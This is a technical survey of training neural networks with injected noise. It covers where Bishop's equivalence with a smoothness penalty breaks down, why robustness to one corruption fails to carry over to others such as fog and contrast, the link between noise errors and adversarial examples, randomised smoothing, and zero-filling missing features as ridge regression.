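The difference is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2m''$, which is zero when the target function is a straight line, in agreement with the exact result for linear regression. If the target curves and the inputs are unevenly spread, no single penalty strength matches both terms.

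Bishop's argument does get the minimum loss nearly right. At kσ = 0.1, the minimum is 0.00498 with noise and 0.00495 with the penalty, even though the penalty shrinks the wave about twice as much. The one-off weight correction that Bishop takes from Webb has the same fault as the penalty. In the sine example, it reduces the wave's height by $k^2\sigma^2$ instead of $k^2\sigma^2/2$.

Soon after Bishop's paper, other researchers were more cautious about the equivalence. An calls the terms that input noise adds to the loss "related to, but distinct from" those in ordinary regularisation. The 1997 paper *Noise Injection* concludes that the accuracy of the Taylor approximation depends on the network's overall smoothness. In the sine example, the accuracy depends on kσ, so the same noise can be small for a slowly varying function and large for a rapidly varying one. *Noise Injection* also suggests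 that it might be useful to combine noise with a smoothness penalty instead of treating one as a substitute for the other.

### Noise also changes what the network fits

An exact identity shows why noise and the penalty differ. For squared error and any kind of noise,

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[(y(x+\xi) - t)^2\right] = (\bar{y}(x) - t)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_\xi\left[y(x+\xi)\right]$$

where $\bar{y}(x)$ is the network's average output over the noise. The variance acts as a penalty on sensitivity. But the first part compares the target with the blurred output $\bar{y}$, whereas a Jacobian penalty leaves the comparison between the target and the clean output unchanged.

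Blurring reduces the height of the network's sine wave from $A$ to $Ae^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. The loss has two parts, the mismatch between the blurred wave and the target, and the variance. The mismatch is smallest at a value of $A$ greater than 1, and the variance is smallest when the wave is flat, so the total loss is smallest at a value of $A$ between these two.

For networks with one hidden layer and a linear output, Reed and colleagues give a formula for the blurred output. It applies to units whose response follows the cumulative Gaussian curve, an S-shape very close to the usual sigmoid. Averaging over Gaussian noise has the same effect on such a unit as changing its weights to

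$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2}}$$

At σ = 0.1, a weight vector of length 1 shrinks to 0.995 and one of length 10 shrinks to 7.1. No vector is longer than 1/σ = 10 after shrinking. Noise therefore barely affects units with gentle slopes and limits the slope of steep ones, while an ordinary penalty on the weights shrinks both. In a test with three hidden units, the formula came close to the average over 2,000 noisy inputs at every point of a grid. The averaging took about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time, and the formula took a few seconds. The formula is not exact for networks with more layers.

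Both effects also appear in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, the study of random feature models. In the limit of many noisy copies of each example, noise adds the ridge penalty described earlier and also changes the activation function, the fixed non-linear function in each unit. Training with only the penalty would therefore produce a different model from training with noise.

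### A finite training set

Bishop's argument uses averages over the whole data distribution, but real training sets are finite. With Gaussian noise and a finite training set, the exact optimum for a fully flexible network is kernel regression, the weighted average of training targets described earlier, with σ as its bandwidth.

For two training points, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the weighted average simplifies to

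$$y(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - 1/2)/\sigma^2}}$$

With σ = 0.5 and an input of 0, the example at 0 has a relative weight of 1 and the example at 1 has a weight of $e^{-2} = 0.135$. The noise-trained function therefore outputs 0.135/1.135 = 0.119, while the first target is 0. By symmetry, its error on the second target is the same size.

The Jacobian penalty gives a different answer because it penalises slopes only at the training inputs and does not constrain the function between them. A fully flexible network can pass exactly through both points and be flat at each. Its total loss is then zero at any penalty strength, and its fit at 0 is exact.

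| Noise level σ | Noise-trained output at x = 0 | Slope halfway between the points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.25 |

With little noise, the fitted function can be far from smooth. At σ = 0.1 it is nearly a step, with a slope of 25 in the middle. The straight line $y = x$ also fits both points and never has a slope above 1, but it passes all of the input noise to the output, so its average error on noisy inputs is 0.01. The step's error is almost zero because noise of this size practically never carries an input halfway to the other point. Training with weak noise therefore favours functions that are flat near the training examples, even if they are very steep elsewhere.

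Real networks have limited flexibility and don't always reach the exact optimum of the noisy loss. In Koistinen and Holmstrom's experiments, kernel regression, which gives that optimum, beat the noise-trained network on the curve problem but did slightly worse on the two-class problem. A network's limits can therefore make it perform worse or better than the exact optimum.

The number of noise draws also matters, because a large enough model can memorise a fixed set of noisy copies. In random feature models, test error typically peaks when the model is just large enough to fit every training example. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* shows that using $\ell$ noisy copies of each example moves this peak from one feature per example to $\ell$ features per example. In one simulation, 180 copies came close to the result for an unlimited number.

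### Very strong noise

A Taylor expansion around zero noise is of little use when noise has destroyed most of the input, but an expansion from the other end works. Suppose a classifier has $C$ classes of equal size and all its inputs have the same length. When σ is very large, the kernel weights are almost equal, and expanding the exponentials gives the score for class $i$ as

$$y_i(x) \approx \frac{1}{C}\left[1 + \frac{x\cdot(\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

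Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average training input of class $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average over all classes. The classifier picks the class whose average most resembles the input, and it depends on the training data only through these averages.

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) reach the same kind of rule for very wide networks of any depth in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. In their calculation, the part of the score that depends on the class averages grows in proportion to the number of training examples per class, while a random background grows only with the square root of that number. Many examples can therefore provide a usable signal together even if each contains almost none.

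The experiments used three sets of small images, including handwritten digits and clothing. Networks with three hidden layers of 128 units were trained on images in which random values replaced a share of the pixels, while the labels stayed correct. Even with 80% of the pixels replaced, accuracy on clean test images was at least about 70% on all three sets, compared with 10% for random guessing. At around 90% replacement, the networks were about as accurate as the class-average rule. Smoothing alone would be a poor description of what they had learned, because the class-average rule also specifies which function remains under heavy noise.

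### Kinks and jumps

The Taylor expansion also requires a function with a second derivative, but many networks do not have one everywhere. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function, outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. A network of ReLUs is made of linear pieces and has no second derivative at the kinks where they meet.

The function $y = |x|$ has such a kink at zero, where its output is 0. Let the prediction error there be $e = y - t$. With Gaussian noise, the average of $|\xi|$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the average squared error is exactly

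$$e^2 + 2e\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} + \sigma^2$$

The middle term is proportional to σ, not to σ². If $e = 0.5$ and σ = 0.1, noise adds 0.090 to the loss. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kink, so a Jacobian penalty based on it would add only 0.010. At σ = 0.01, noise adds 0.0081 and the penalty would add 0.0001, so the penalty's relative error grows as the noise shrinks. If the output is too low, with $e = -0.5$, noise with σ = 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.070.

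For a ReLU network, the accuracy of the Jacobian penalty depends on the distance from a training input to the nearest kink. If that distance is many times σ, the function is effectively linear over the typical range of the noise and the penalty is accurate. If it is comparable to σ or smaller, the kink contributes a term proportional to σ, unless the prediction error is zero.

Over a large data set, the average effect is again proportional to σ², because the share of inputs within about σ of a given kink is proportional to σ and so is the effect on each. The curvature term remains, because the second derivative of a ReLU behaves like an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. Standard software sets this derivative to zero, so a program that computed Bishop's two-term formula for a ReLU network would miss the curvature entirely.

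In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) give evidence that the missing curvature can affect training. They studied derivatives with respect to the weights, not the inputs, but the loss splits into the same two parts, and they name Bishop's paper as one that neglects the second. On ImageNet, networks with ReLUs and networks with GELUs, a smooth alternative, both reached 76.8% accuracy without a penalty. Penalising the size of the loss gradient improved the GELU networks over a range of strengths but made the ReLU networks worse. Making the GELU's bend sharper reduced accuracy only in the penalised networks.

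Jumps are a more extreme case than kinks. The simulations in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* use units that output only −1 or 1. Their slope is zero except at the jump, where it is undefined, so a Jacobian penalty computed at the training inputs would be zero. But noise still makes the units flip, and its effect matches a ridge penalty of a specific size.

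### Noise with a non-zero average

Gaussian noise has no first-order effect on the loss because positive and negative changes cancel out. Impulse noise shifts values towards 0.5 on average, which leaves a first-order term. Wiemann and colleagues derive it as

$$c\sum_i\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x_i\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

where $L$ is the loss for one example and $c$ is the probability of replacement. They call this a Jacobian regularisation and show that it can't exceed a multiple of the gradient's length. But an upper limit does not make the term a penalty, because it can be negative. A model with one feature, $y = x$, shows this at $x = 0.9$ and $c = 0.4$:

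| Target | Clean squared error | First-order term | Second-order term | Average noisy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.010 | +0.032 | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | −0.032 | 0.164 | 0.142 |

Impulse noise lowers this input on average, which increases the error when the output is already too low and partly corrects it when the output is too high. The first-order term therefore acts as a systematic shift in the data, which the network can learn to offset, rather than as a penalty on large slopes.

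In the second-order part of the derivation, Wiemann and colleagues also drop the terms that combine two different pixels, because these are proportional to $c^2$ instead of $c$. They add that the terms average to zero over large enough batches, but the average is $c^2(\tfrac{1}{2} - x_i)(\tfrac{1}{2} - x_j)$, which is generally not zero, however large the batch. These terms can still add up to a large total because an image has far more pairs of pixels than pixels. For a model that averages 100 features, all equal to 0.9, the single-feature terms add up to 0.0016 at $c = 0.4$, while the pair terms add up to 0.025, about 15 times as much.

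Subtracting $c/2$ from every value of the noisy input and dividing the result by $1 - c$ makes the noisy input equal the clean one on average. This removes the first-order term and the terms for pairs, but the division increases the remaining variation.

For Gaussian noise, Wiemann and colleagues describe the effect as a "curvature penalty", which seems to contradict Bishop's result that noise penalises slopes. The two descriptions refer to different curvatures. Wiemann and colleagues mean the curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs. For the squared error $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - t\rVert^2$, its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

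$$\nabla^2 L = J^\top J + \sum_k (y_k - t_k)\,\nabla^2 y_k$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian. Adding up the diagonal of the first part gives the sum of squared slopes, which is the Jacobian penalty. The second part gives Bishop's curvature term. Even a linear network has a curved loss, so the "curvature penalty" for such a network consists entirely of slopes.

Optimisation methods often use the same split to avoid computing second derivatives. They keep only $J^\top J$, which is called the Gauss–Newton approximation. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) shows that if no output has a curvature above $L_r$, the resulting error is at most $L_r$ times the sum of the absolute prediction errors. The approximation is therefore good for a network that nearly fits its targets. But this limits only the size of the omitted part at a given point, and the sine example shows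 that a small omitted part can still move the minimum.

### Random steps during training

Even a penalty that reproduced the average noisy loss exactly would not reproduce training with noise, because each training step uses only one or a few draws of the noise. Camuto and colleagues (2021) separate the average effect of noise, which they call explicit, from the implicit effect of the random variation around that average. At fixed weights, the variation in the gradient averages to zero, but it can still bias the result of training because the weights change after every step.

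They illustrate this by simulating a single weight for 10,000 steps on the loss $w^4/4 - w^2/2$, which has minima at −1 and 1. They added skewed random steps with occasional very large jumps. The values where the weight spent most of its time were away from the minima, and were further away when the jumps were more extreme or more skewed.

For neural networks, they varied how many noise draws each step averaged over, and used the whole data set at every step so that the injected noise was the only source of randomness. On a problem with sine waves, training loss gradually fell as the number of draws increased. They then took networks that averaged over 16 draws and added artificial randomness to the gradients. Skewed randomness with large jumps reproduced the course of training with a single draw, but Gaussian randomness did not and led to a lower loss. This suggests that the harm came from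 the shape of the random variation as well as its size.

The averaged penalty's advantage on new images held consistently for convolutional networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Camuto and colleagues added noise to the hidden layers as well as the inputs, so input noise alone may have a weaker effect. Large jumps may also do some good by helping training escape narrow minima, but in these experiments any such benefit did not make up for the bias.

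### Noise that leaves the data's surface

Adding noise to an input while keeping its target assumes that the noise doesn't change the correct target. This assumption can fail when the noise moves the input off the surface on which the data lie. If each input has 1,000 values but the data vary in only 10 directions, on average 99% of the noise's squared length is perpendicular to that surface.

Jacobsen and colleagues compared ways of keeping noise near the surface. They trained a network with three layers of 64 units on 200 points, chose the best noise level for each method, and repeated each experiment five times. One surface was a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up so that neighbouring turns are close together in space but far apart along the sheet. The table shows the test error on the Swiss roll relative to training without noise, with standard errors.

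| Noise | Relative error on the Swiss roll |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 ± 0.18 |
| Ordinary Gaussian | 1.00 ± 0.19 |
| Projected onto the tangent plane | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
| Along the shortest path on the surface | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Random walk on the surface | 0.46 ± 0.05 |

Ordinary noise did not help on the Swiss roll, while noise that stayed on the surface more than halved the error. On the five other shapes, the differences between methods were small compared with their uncertainty. On one of these, a thin ring, every kind of noise raised the average error.

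The small-noise formula does not easily explain the Swiss roll result. Ordinary noise has the same variance along the surface as tangent noise, so it penalises slopes along the surface equally. It also penalises slopes away from the surface, but a flexible network can avoid that penalty by keeping its output constant in that direction. The difference in results therefore suggests that the noise was too large for the formula, or that the network could not fully adapt. Larger noise can move a point towards the next layer of the roll, where the correct output is different.

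### Networks that come to depend on the noise

Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, found that recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each time step, can perform worse when the noise used in training is removed. If noise acted only as a regulariser, removing it after training should leave performance the same or improve it. The networks were trained on tasks such as computing a sine, navigating a maze and tracking a position. Those trained with enough noise inside the activation function made the smallest errors with noise still present, often at about the training level. Those trained with noise added after the activation function did best without noise.

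The cause is the same shift that appears at a kink. A ReLU that receives zero plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ cuts off the negative half, so its average output is 0.40σ instead of zero. The rest of the network learns to compensate for this extra output. When the noise is removed, the compensation remains and makes the answers systematically wrong.

Training can also favour moving units towards the kink, where the ReLU cuts off part of the noise and so makes the network's output steadier. The variance of the ReLU's output is only 0.34σ² at the kink, compared with σ² where the function is linear. Noise added after the activation function is not cut off, so the same move brings no benefit. In experiments with a single unit, Eckstein and Srinivasan found that the best operating point moved towards the cut-off as the noise added before the activation function became stronger relative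 to the noise added after it.

The effect also appeared in a simple feedforward network that computed a sine, so it is not limited to recurrent networks. It disappeared when the training noise was very low, and it did not appear in the image classifiers that Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained on corrupted pictures, which always did best on clean test images.

Smoothing alone does not produce this dependence on noise in the earlier sine example. After training with input noise, the network outputs a wave of height $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$ on clean inputs. On noisy inputs, the average height falls further, to $e^{-k^2\sigma^2}$, so removing the noise brings the output closer to the target. A network that gets worse when the noise is removed has learned to use the noise in its computation, which a penalty on its slopes cannot describe.

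## Why tolerance of one kind of noise does not carry over to others

Training with noise prepares a network mainly for the noise it was trained on. The Jacobian penalty makes the network less sensitive to input changes overall, but fog, blur and deliberate attacks each move an image in particular directions, and sensitivity in those directions may stay the same or even rise.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

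Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of a ResNet-50 to classify distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each copy trained on one kind of distortion and classified photographs with that distortion much more accurately than people did. On other distortions, the copies were sometimes slightly more accurate than a network trained on ordinary photographs and sometimes less accurate.

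The clearest failure involved salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise and uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to each pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either kind performed close to random guessing on the other.

Adding more distortions to the training set did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained a single network on eight distortions, leaving out one of the two noise types. It reached high accuracy on all eight but only 11% to 14% on the omitted noise. Random guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained directly on that noise got more than 70%. The test may exaggerate the failure on uniform noise, because the researchers turned the pictures grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding that noise. The training set contained grey pictures and low-contrast pictures, but not in combination with uniform noise.

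A change that people can hardly see may undo the benefit of noise training. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy on noisy pictures was 67.5%, compared with 40.3% for a network trained on clean pictures. JPEG compression removed most of this advantage. On the published ImageNet-C files, which hold the same kind of noisy pictures after compression, the two networks scored 40.3% and 36.6%.

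### Fog, contrast and the frequencies in a picture

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) explains much of this pattern in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up its broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up its edges and fine texture. In photographs, the low-frequency waves are much stronger, but Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it mostly obscures the high-frequency waves.

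Fog and low contrast mainly affect an image's low frequencies, which are the gradual changes in brightness across it. Fog changes the brightness of large areas. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the average, so the change is a faint negative of the image and has the same mostly low frequencies. Yin and colleagues proposed that noise training teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, which helps it with noise but hurts it in fog.

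A linear model with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose it has to predict a quantity $z$ with variance 1 from a coarse feature $u$ and a fine feature $v$:

$$u = 2\,(z + e_1), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z + e_2)$$

The errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent, with variance 0.25. Both features are equally informative, but the same added noise harms the fine feature more because its values are smaller. The table compares the best clean-trained model with the best model for Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5. "Fog" means a random disturbance of only the coarse feature, with standard deviation 2.

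| | Clean-trained | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for the coarse feature | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Slope for the fine feature | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Sum of squared slopes | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Squared error, clean inputs | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Squared error, Gaussian noise | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Squared error, "fog" | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Noise training cuts the sum of squared slopes by three quarters, which makes the model much smoother by the measure in Bishop's penalty. But it does so by shifting the model's reliance from the fine feature to the coarse one, so disturbing the coarse feature now does more harm.

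Yin and colleagues found the same trade-off in a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each batch of training images, they drew a noise level between 0 and 0.1. The table gives accuracy for each corruption, averaged over five severities. AutoAugment is a training method that applies a varied mix of image transformations.

| Test images | Clean-trained | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
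| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 85.6% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Here, training with Gaussian noise carried over well to glass blur and, unlike in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, to impulse noise. But it nearly tripled the error on fog, from 10% to 28%. Similarly, on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 45% to 70% on Gaussian noise but fell from 57% to 47% on fog.

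Two further tests support the explanation. Yin and colleagues added single waves of a fixed strength to the test pictures, one frequency at a time. The clean-trained network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. They also trained a network, without noise, that had a filter at its input to remove high frequencies from every picture. Like the noise-trained network, it got better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast.

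Frequency does not explain everything, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, as expected, but its accuracy on the harshest real fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can safely ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information that identifies an object.

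AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption in the benchmark except pixelation, even though its designers had tuned it only for clean accuracy and Yin and colleagues had removed its changes to brightness and contrast. This suggests that variety in training matters more than imitating any particular corruption. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) extended this idea by adding waves of many frequencies to AugMix, which made a network less sensitive across the whole frequency range.

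### Partial transfer in newer experiments

In 2026, Wiemann and colleagues found that noise training can also reduce error on other kinds of corruption, in contrast to the trade-off seen in the 2018 and 2019 results. With their schedule of occasional noisy epochs, average error on CIFAR-100 across the 12 corruptions other than noise fell from 47.1% to 43.2% with Gaussian noise and to 43.8% with impulse noise.

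That average alone does not contradict the earlier work. In Yin and colleagues' results, average accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise also rose slightly with Gaussian training, from 80.6% to 81.4%, because gains on blur and pixelation outweighed the large losses on fog and contrast. The stronger evidence is Wiemann and colleagues' separate error rates for those two corruptions on ImageNet:

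| Network and corruption | No noise | Gaussian | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, fog | 87.3% | 86.5% | 85.9% |
| ResNet50, low contrast | 95.1% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| ViT, fog | 70.7% | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| ViT, low contrast | 81.8% | 79.3% | 79.8% |

The gains are small, but the heavy losses seen in 2019 did not recur. Across all 20 combinations of network, training method and noise, error rose by at most 1.2 points on fog and 0.3 points on low contrast. Error also mostly fell on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as drawings and sculptures. With Gaussian noise, the ViT's error on ImageNet-R fell from 55.9% to 53.8%.

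The amount of noise probably accounts for much of the difference. Yin and colleagues added noise to every training picture, though often only a little. Wiemann and colleagues used noise in one epoch out of six and limited its effect on the weights. When they trained their CIFAR-100 network with Gaussian noise in every epoch, the error on corruptions other than noise rose to 51.9%, compared with 47.1% for clean training. Alternating clean and noisy epochs gave an error of 41.5%. Regular training on clean pictures encourages a network to keep using fine detail. The ImageNet networks also started from pretrained weights, so a short period of noise was less likely to change what they relied on.

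Current systems still have difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of images. According to n-tv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026), a study of more than 200 models found that they struggle with rough silhouettes that people recognise reliably, such as that of a cat.

### Random and worst-case changes

In the earlier average of 100 features, a worst-case change moved the output 10 times as far as typical noise of the same length. A similar calculation works for any linear model. With weights $w$ and $d$ inputs, a change $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$ moves the output by $w \cdot \delta$. The largest possible movement is $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$, when $\delta$ points along $w$. A random direction favours none of the $d$ dimensions, so on average only $1/d$ of its squared length lies along $w$:

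$$\text{typical change} \approx \frac{\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{worst change} = \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$$

The worst change is $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as a typical one whatever the weights are, where $d$ is the number of inputs. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs, so the ratio is about 55. Training with noise shrinks $\lVert w\rVert$, which reduces both changes by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged.

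Ford and colleagues used the same geometry to argue that errors on noisy images and vulnerability to attack are closely linked. If a linear classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the curve below it. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of $0.1\sqrt{3072} = 5.54$, about 24 times as far.

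Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula for linear models also held for several image classifiers. For each picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used an attack algorithm to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. On this view, the networks' ordinary error rate on noisy pictures already implies that there are errors nearby, which explains why small attacks succeed without assuming any strange feature of neural networks.

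The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality supports part of the argument for any classifier. If the error rate $\mu$ on noisy copies is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within a distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This bound applies to distances from the noisy copies, so the evidence about the distance from the clean picture comes from experiments.

Despite the link between the two kinds of error, noise training is not a good defence, because the error rate under noise has to become extremely small before the distance to the nearest error grows much. For a linear classifier at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at least 0.5 away only if the error rate is below about 3 in 10 million. Real networks have far higher error rates. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of up to σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly but only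 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

In experiments by Ford and colleagues, noise training improved resistance to attack, but less than adversarial training, which searches for harmful perturbations during training and teaches the network to withstand them. Adversarial training also made the networks more tolerant of noise, as the argument implies, but it did not give general robustness either. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the network trained on clean images. For one handwritten-digit network, however, adversarial training protected against small attacks without improving accuracy on noisy images, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a decision boundary that is far from linear.

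### Randomised smoothing

Noise can give a guarantee against every small attack if the classifier also uses it at test time. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many noisy copies of a picture, runs an ordinary network on each and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the picture without changing the result of the vote. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, more than half, gets the winning answer, the result stays the same for every change shorter than

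$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius $R$ is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16.

The proof assumes the worst network compatible with the vote. Suppose the network classifies 99% of the noisy copies as "cat". Moving the picture moves the whole cloud of copies with it. The attacker can succeed with the shortest move if all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. This boundary must be 2.33σ from the centre of the cloud to cut off exactly 1% of it. "Cat" loses its majority only when the centre reaches the boundary, so a move shorter than 2.33σ cannot succeed against any network with this vote.

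The formula is the same as Ford and colleagues' distance for a linear classifier, with $\mu = 1 - p$, but here it gives a guaranteed minimum distance for any network, however jagged its boundaries. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a single run of the network on the clean picture may still be easy to attack.

Cohen and colleagues trained the network with the same noise that they used in the vote. A network trained on clean pictures would rarely recognise ones with this much noise, so $p$ would be too low for a useful radius.

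Accuracy fell considerably. The table gives their 2019 results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Noise level σ | Ordinary accuracy of the vote | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
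| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The clean-trained ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests got 76% of the pictures right. More noise allows larger radii but makes more pictures unrecognisable.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. The program cannot run the network on every possible noisy copy, so it estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program gave no answer for 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close.

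*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that combined smoothing with adversarial training to certify larger radii, and work that varied the noise between directions to certify regions other than a ball. With equal noise in all directions, the guarantee covers only changes of small total length. This excludes most everyday corruptions, including fog and snow, which change an image far more. For example, a standard-size ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, and brightening all of them equally stays within a radius of 1.16 only if each value rises by less than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

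### Feedback connections and dropout

In a 2026 study in *Patterns*, noise inside the network during training also improved robustness to noise in the input, but the effect depended on the network's design. The study, first released as the preprint *Sensory robustness through top-down feedback and neural stochasticity in recurrent vision models* (Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2025), examined feedback connections, which carry signals from later layers back to earlier ones. The brain's visual system has many such connections, unlike most artificial vision systems, which have none. The researchers had expected feedback alone to make networks robust, according to idw's *Brain research* (2026), but it helped little.

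*Feedback Needs Noise* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which Greco and colleagues trained small three-layer recurrent networks to classify CIFAR pictures, with and without feedback from the highest layer to the first. They gave both designs the same number of weights and trained each with and without dropout, which here silenced a random half of the units. All four versions classified about 70% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. On noisy pictures, feedback without dropout made the networks less accurate. The networks with both feedback and dropout did best on noisy pictures and against targeted changes.

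In one control experiment, keeping dropout on during testing lowered accuracy in every version, so dropout's benefit came from its effect on learning. In another, replacing dropout with Gaussian noise on the units' activity made the networks less robust, and feedback no longer gave an advantage, so random disturbance in general was not enough to produce the benefit.

Maier points out several limits. The networks were far less accurate than current vision systems, and the attacks were weak because the researchers computed them on a different, smaller network. Each network also viewed a picture for ten steps, with new pixel noise at each step, so a recurrent network could average some of the noise away. In *Deep Feedback Models*, Calhas and Oliveira (2026) report robustness to several types of noise in another design with feedback, and they emphasise the feedback itself. It therefore remains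 open whether feedback needs dropout in general or only in networks like those in the *Patterns* study.

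## Missing features as noise, and zero-filling as a ridge penalty

Dropout on a network's inputs and filling missing features with zero both multiply each feature by a random 0 or 1, so missing values are a kind of noise. For a linear model, the average effect of this noise includes a ridge penalty, as with added noise, and the result is exact at any missingness rate. But zero-filling also shrinks the model's output, and a model trained on complete records cannot correct for this, however many redundant features it uses.

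### From masks to a penalty

The size of Gaussian noise doesn't depend on the feature's value, but masking changes a feature $x_i$ by either 0 or $-x_i$, so large values can change the most and a value of zero never changes. Masking also has a nonzero average effect, since the average of $m_i x_i$ is $\rho x_i$, where $m_i$ is the feature's entry in the mask and $\rho$ is the observed rate.

Suppose that a linear model has weights $\theta$ and that features go missing completely at random, independently of one another and at the same rate. The model's output, $\sum_i \theta_i m_i x_i$, then has mean $\rho\,\theta\cdot x$ and variance $\rho(1-\rho)\sum_i\theta_i^2x_i^2$. Its average squared error for a target $t$ is the squared distance from the mean to the target, plus the variance:

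$$\mathbb{E}_m\left[\left(\sum_i\theta_i m_i x_i - t\right)^2\right] = (\rho\,\theta\cdot x - t)^2 + \rho(1-\rho)\sum_i\theta_i^2x_i^2$$

Ayme and colleagues average this over the data. Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected squared error on complete inputs and $R_{\text{imp}}(\theta)$ the error on zero-filled ones. If every feature has the same mean square $L^2$, which is 1 for standardised features, then

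$$R_{\text{imp}}(\theta) = R(\rho\theta) + L^2\rho(1-\rho)\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first part is the error that the model would have on complete inputs if all its weights were multiplied by ρ. The second is a penalty on the squared weights. Writing $u = \rho\theta$ turns the sum into ordinary ridge regression:

$$R(u) + \lambda\lVert u\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = L^2\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

The best weights for zero-filled inputs are therefore the ridge weights $u$ divided by ρ. The paper divides by $L^2\rho$, which is correct only for $L = 1$. With $L = 1$, the strength λ is 0.11 when 10% of the values are missing, 1 when 50% are, and 9 when 90% are.

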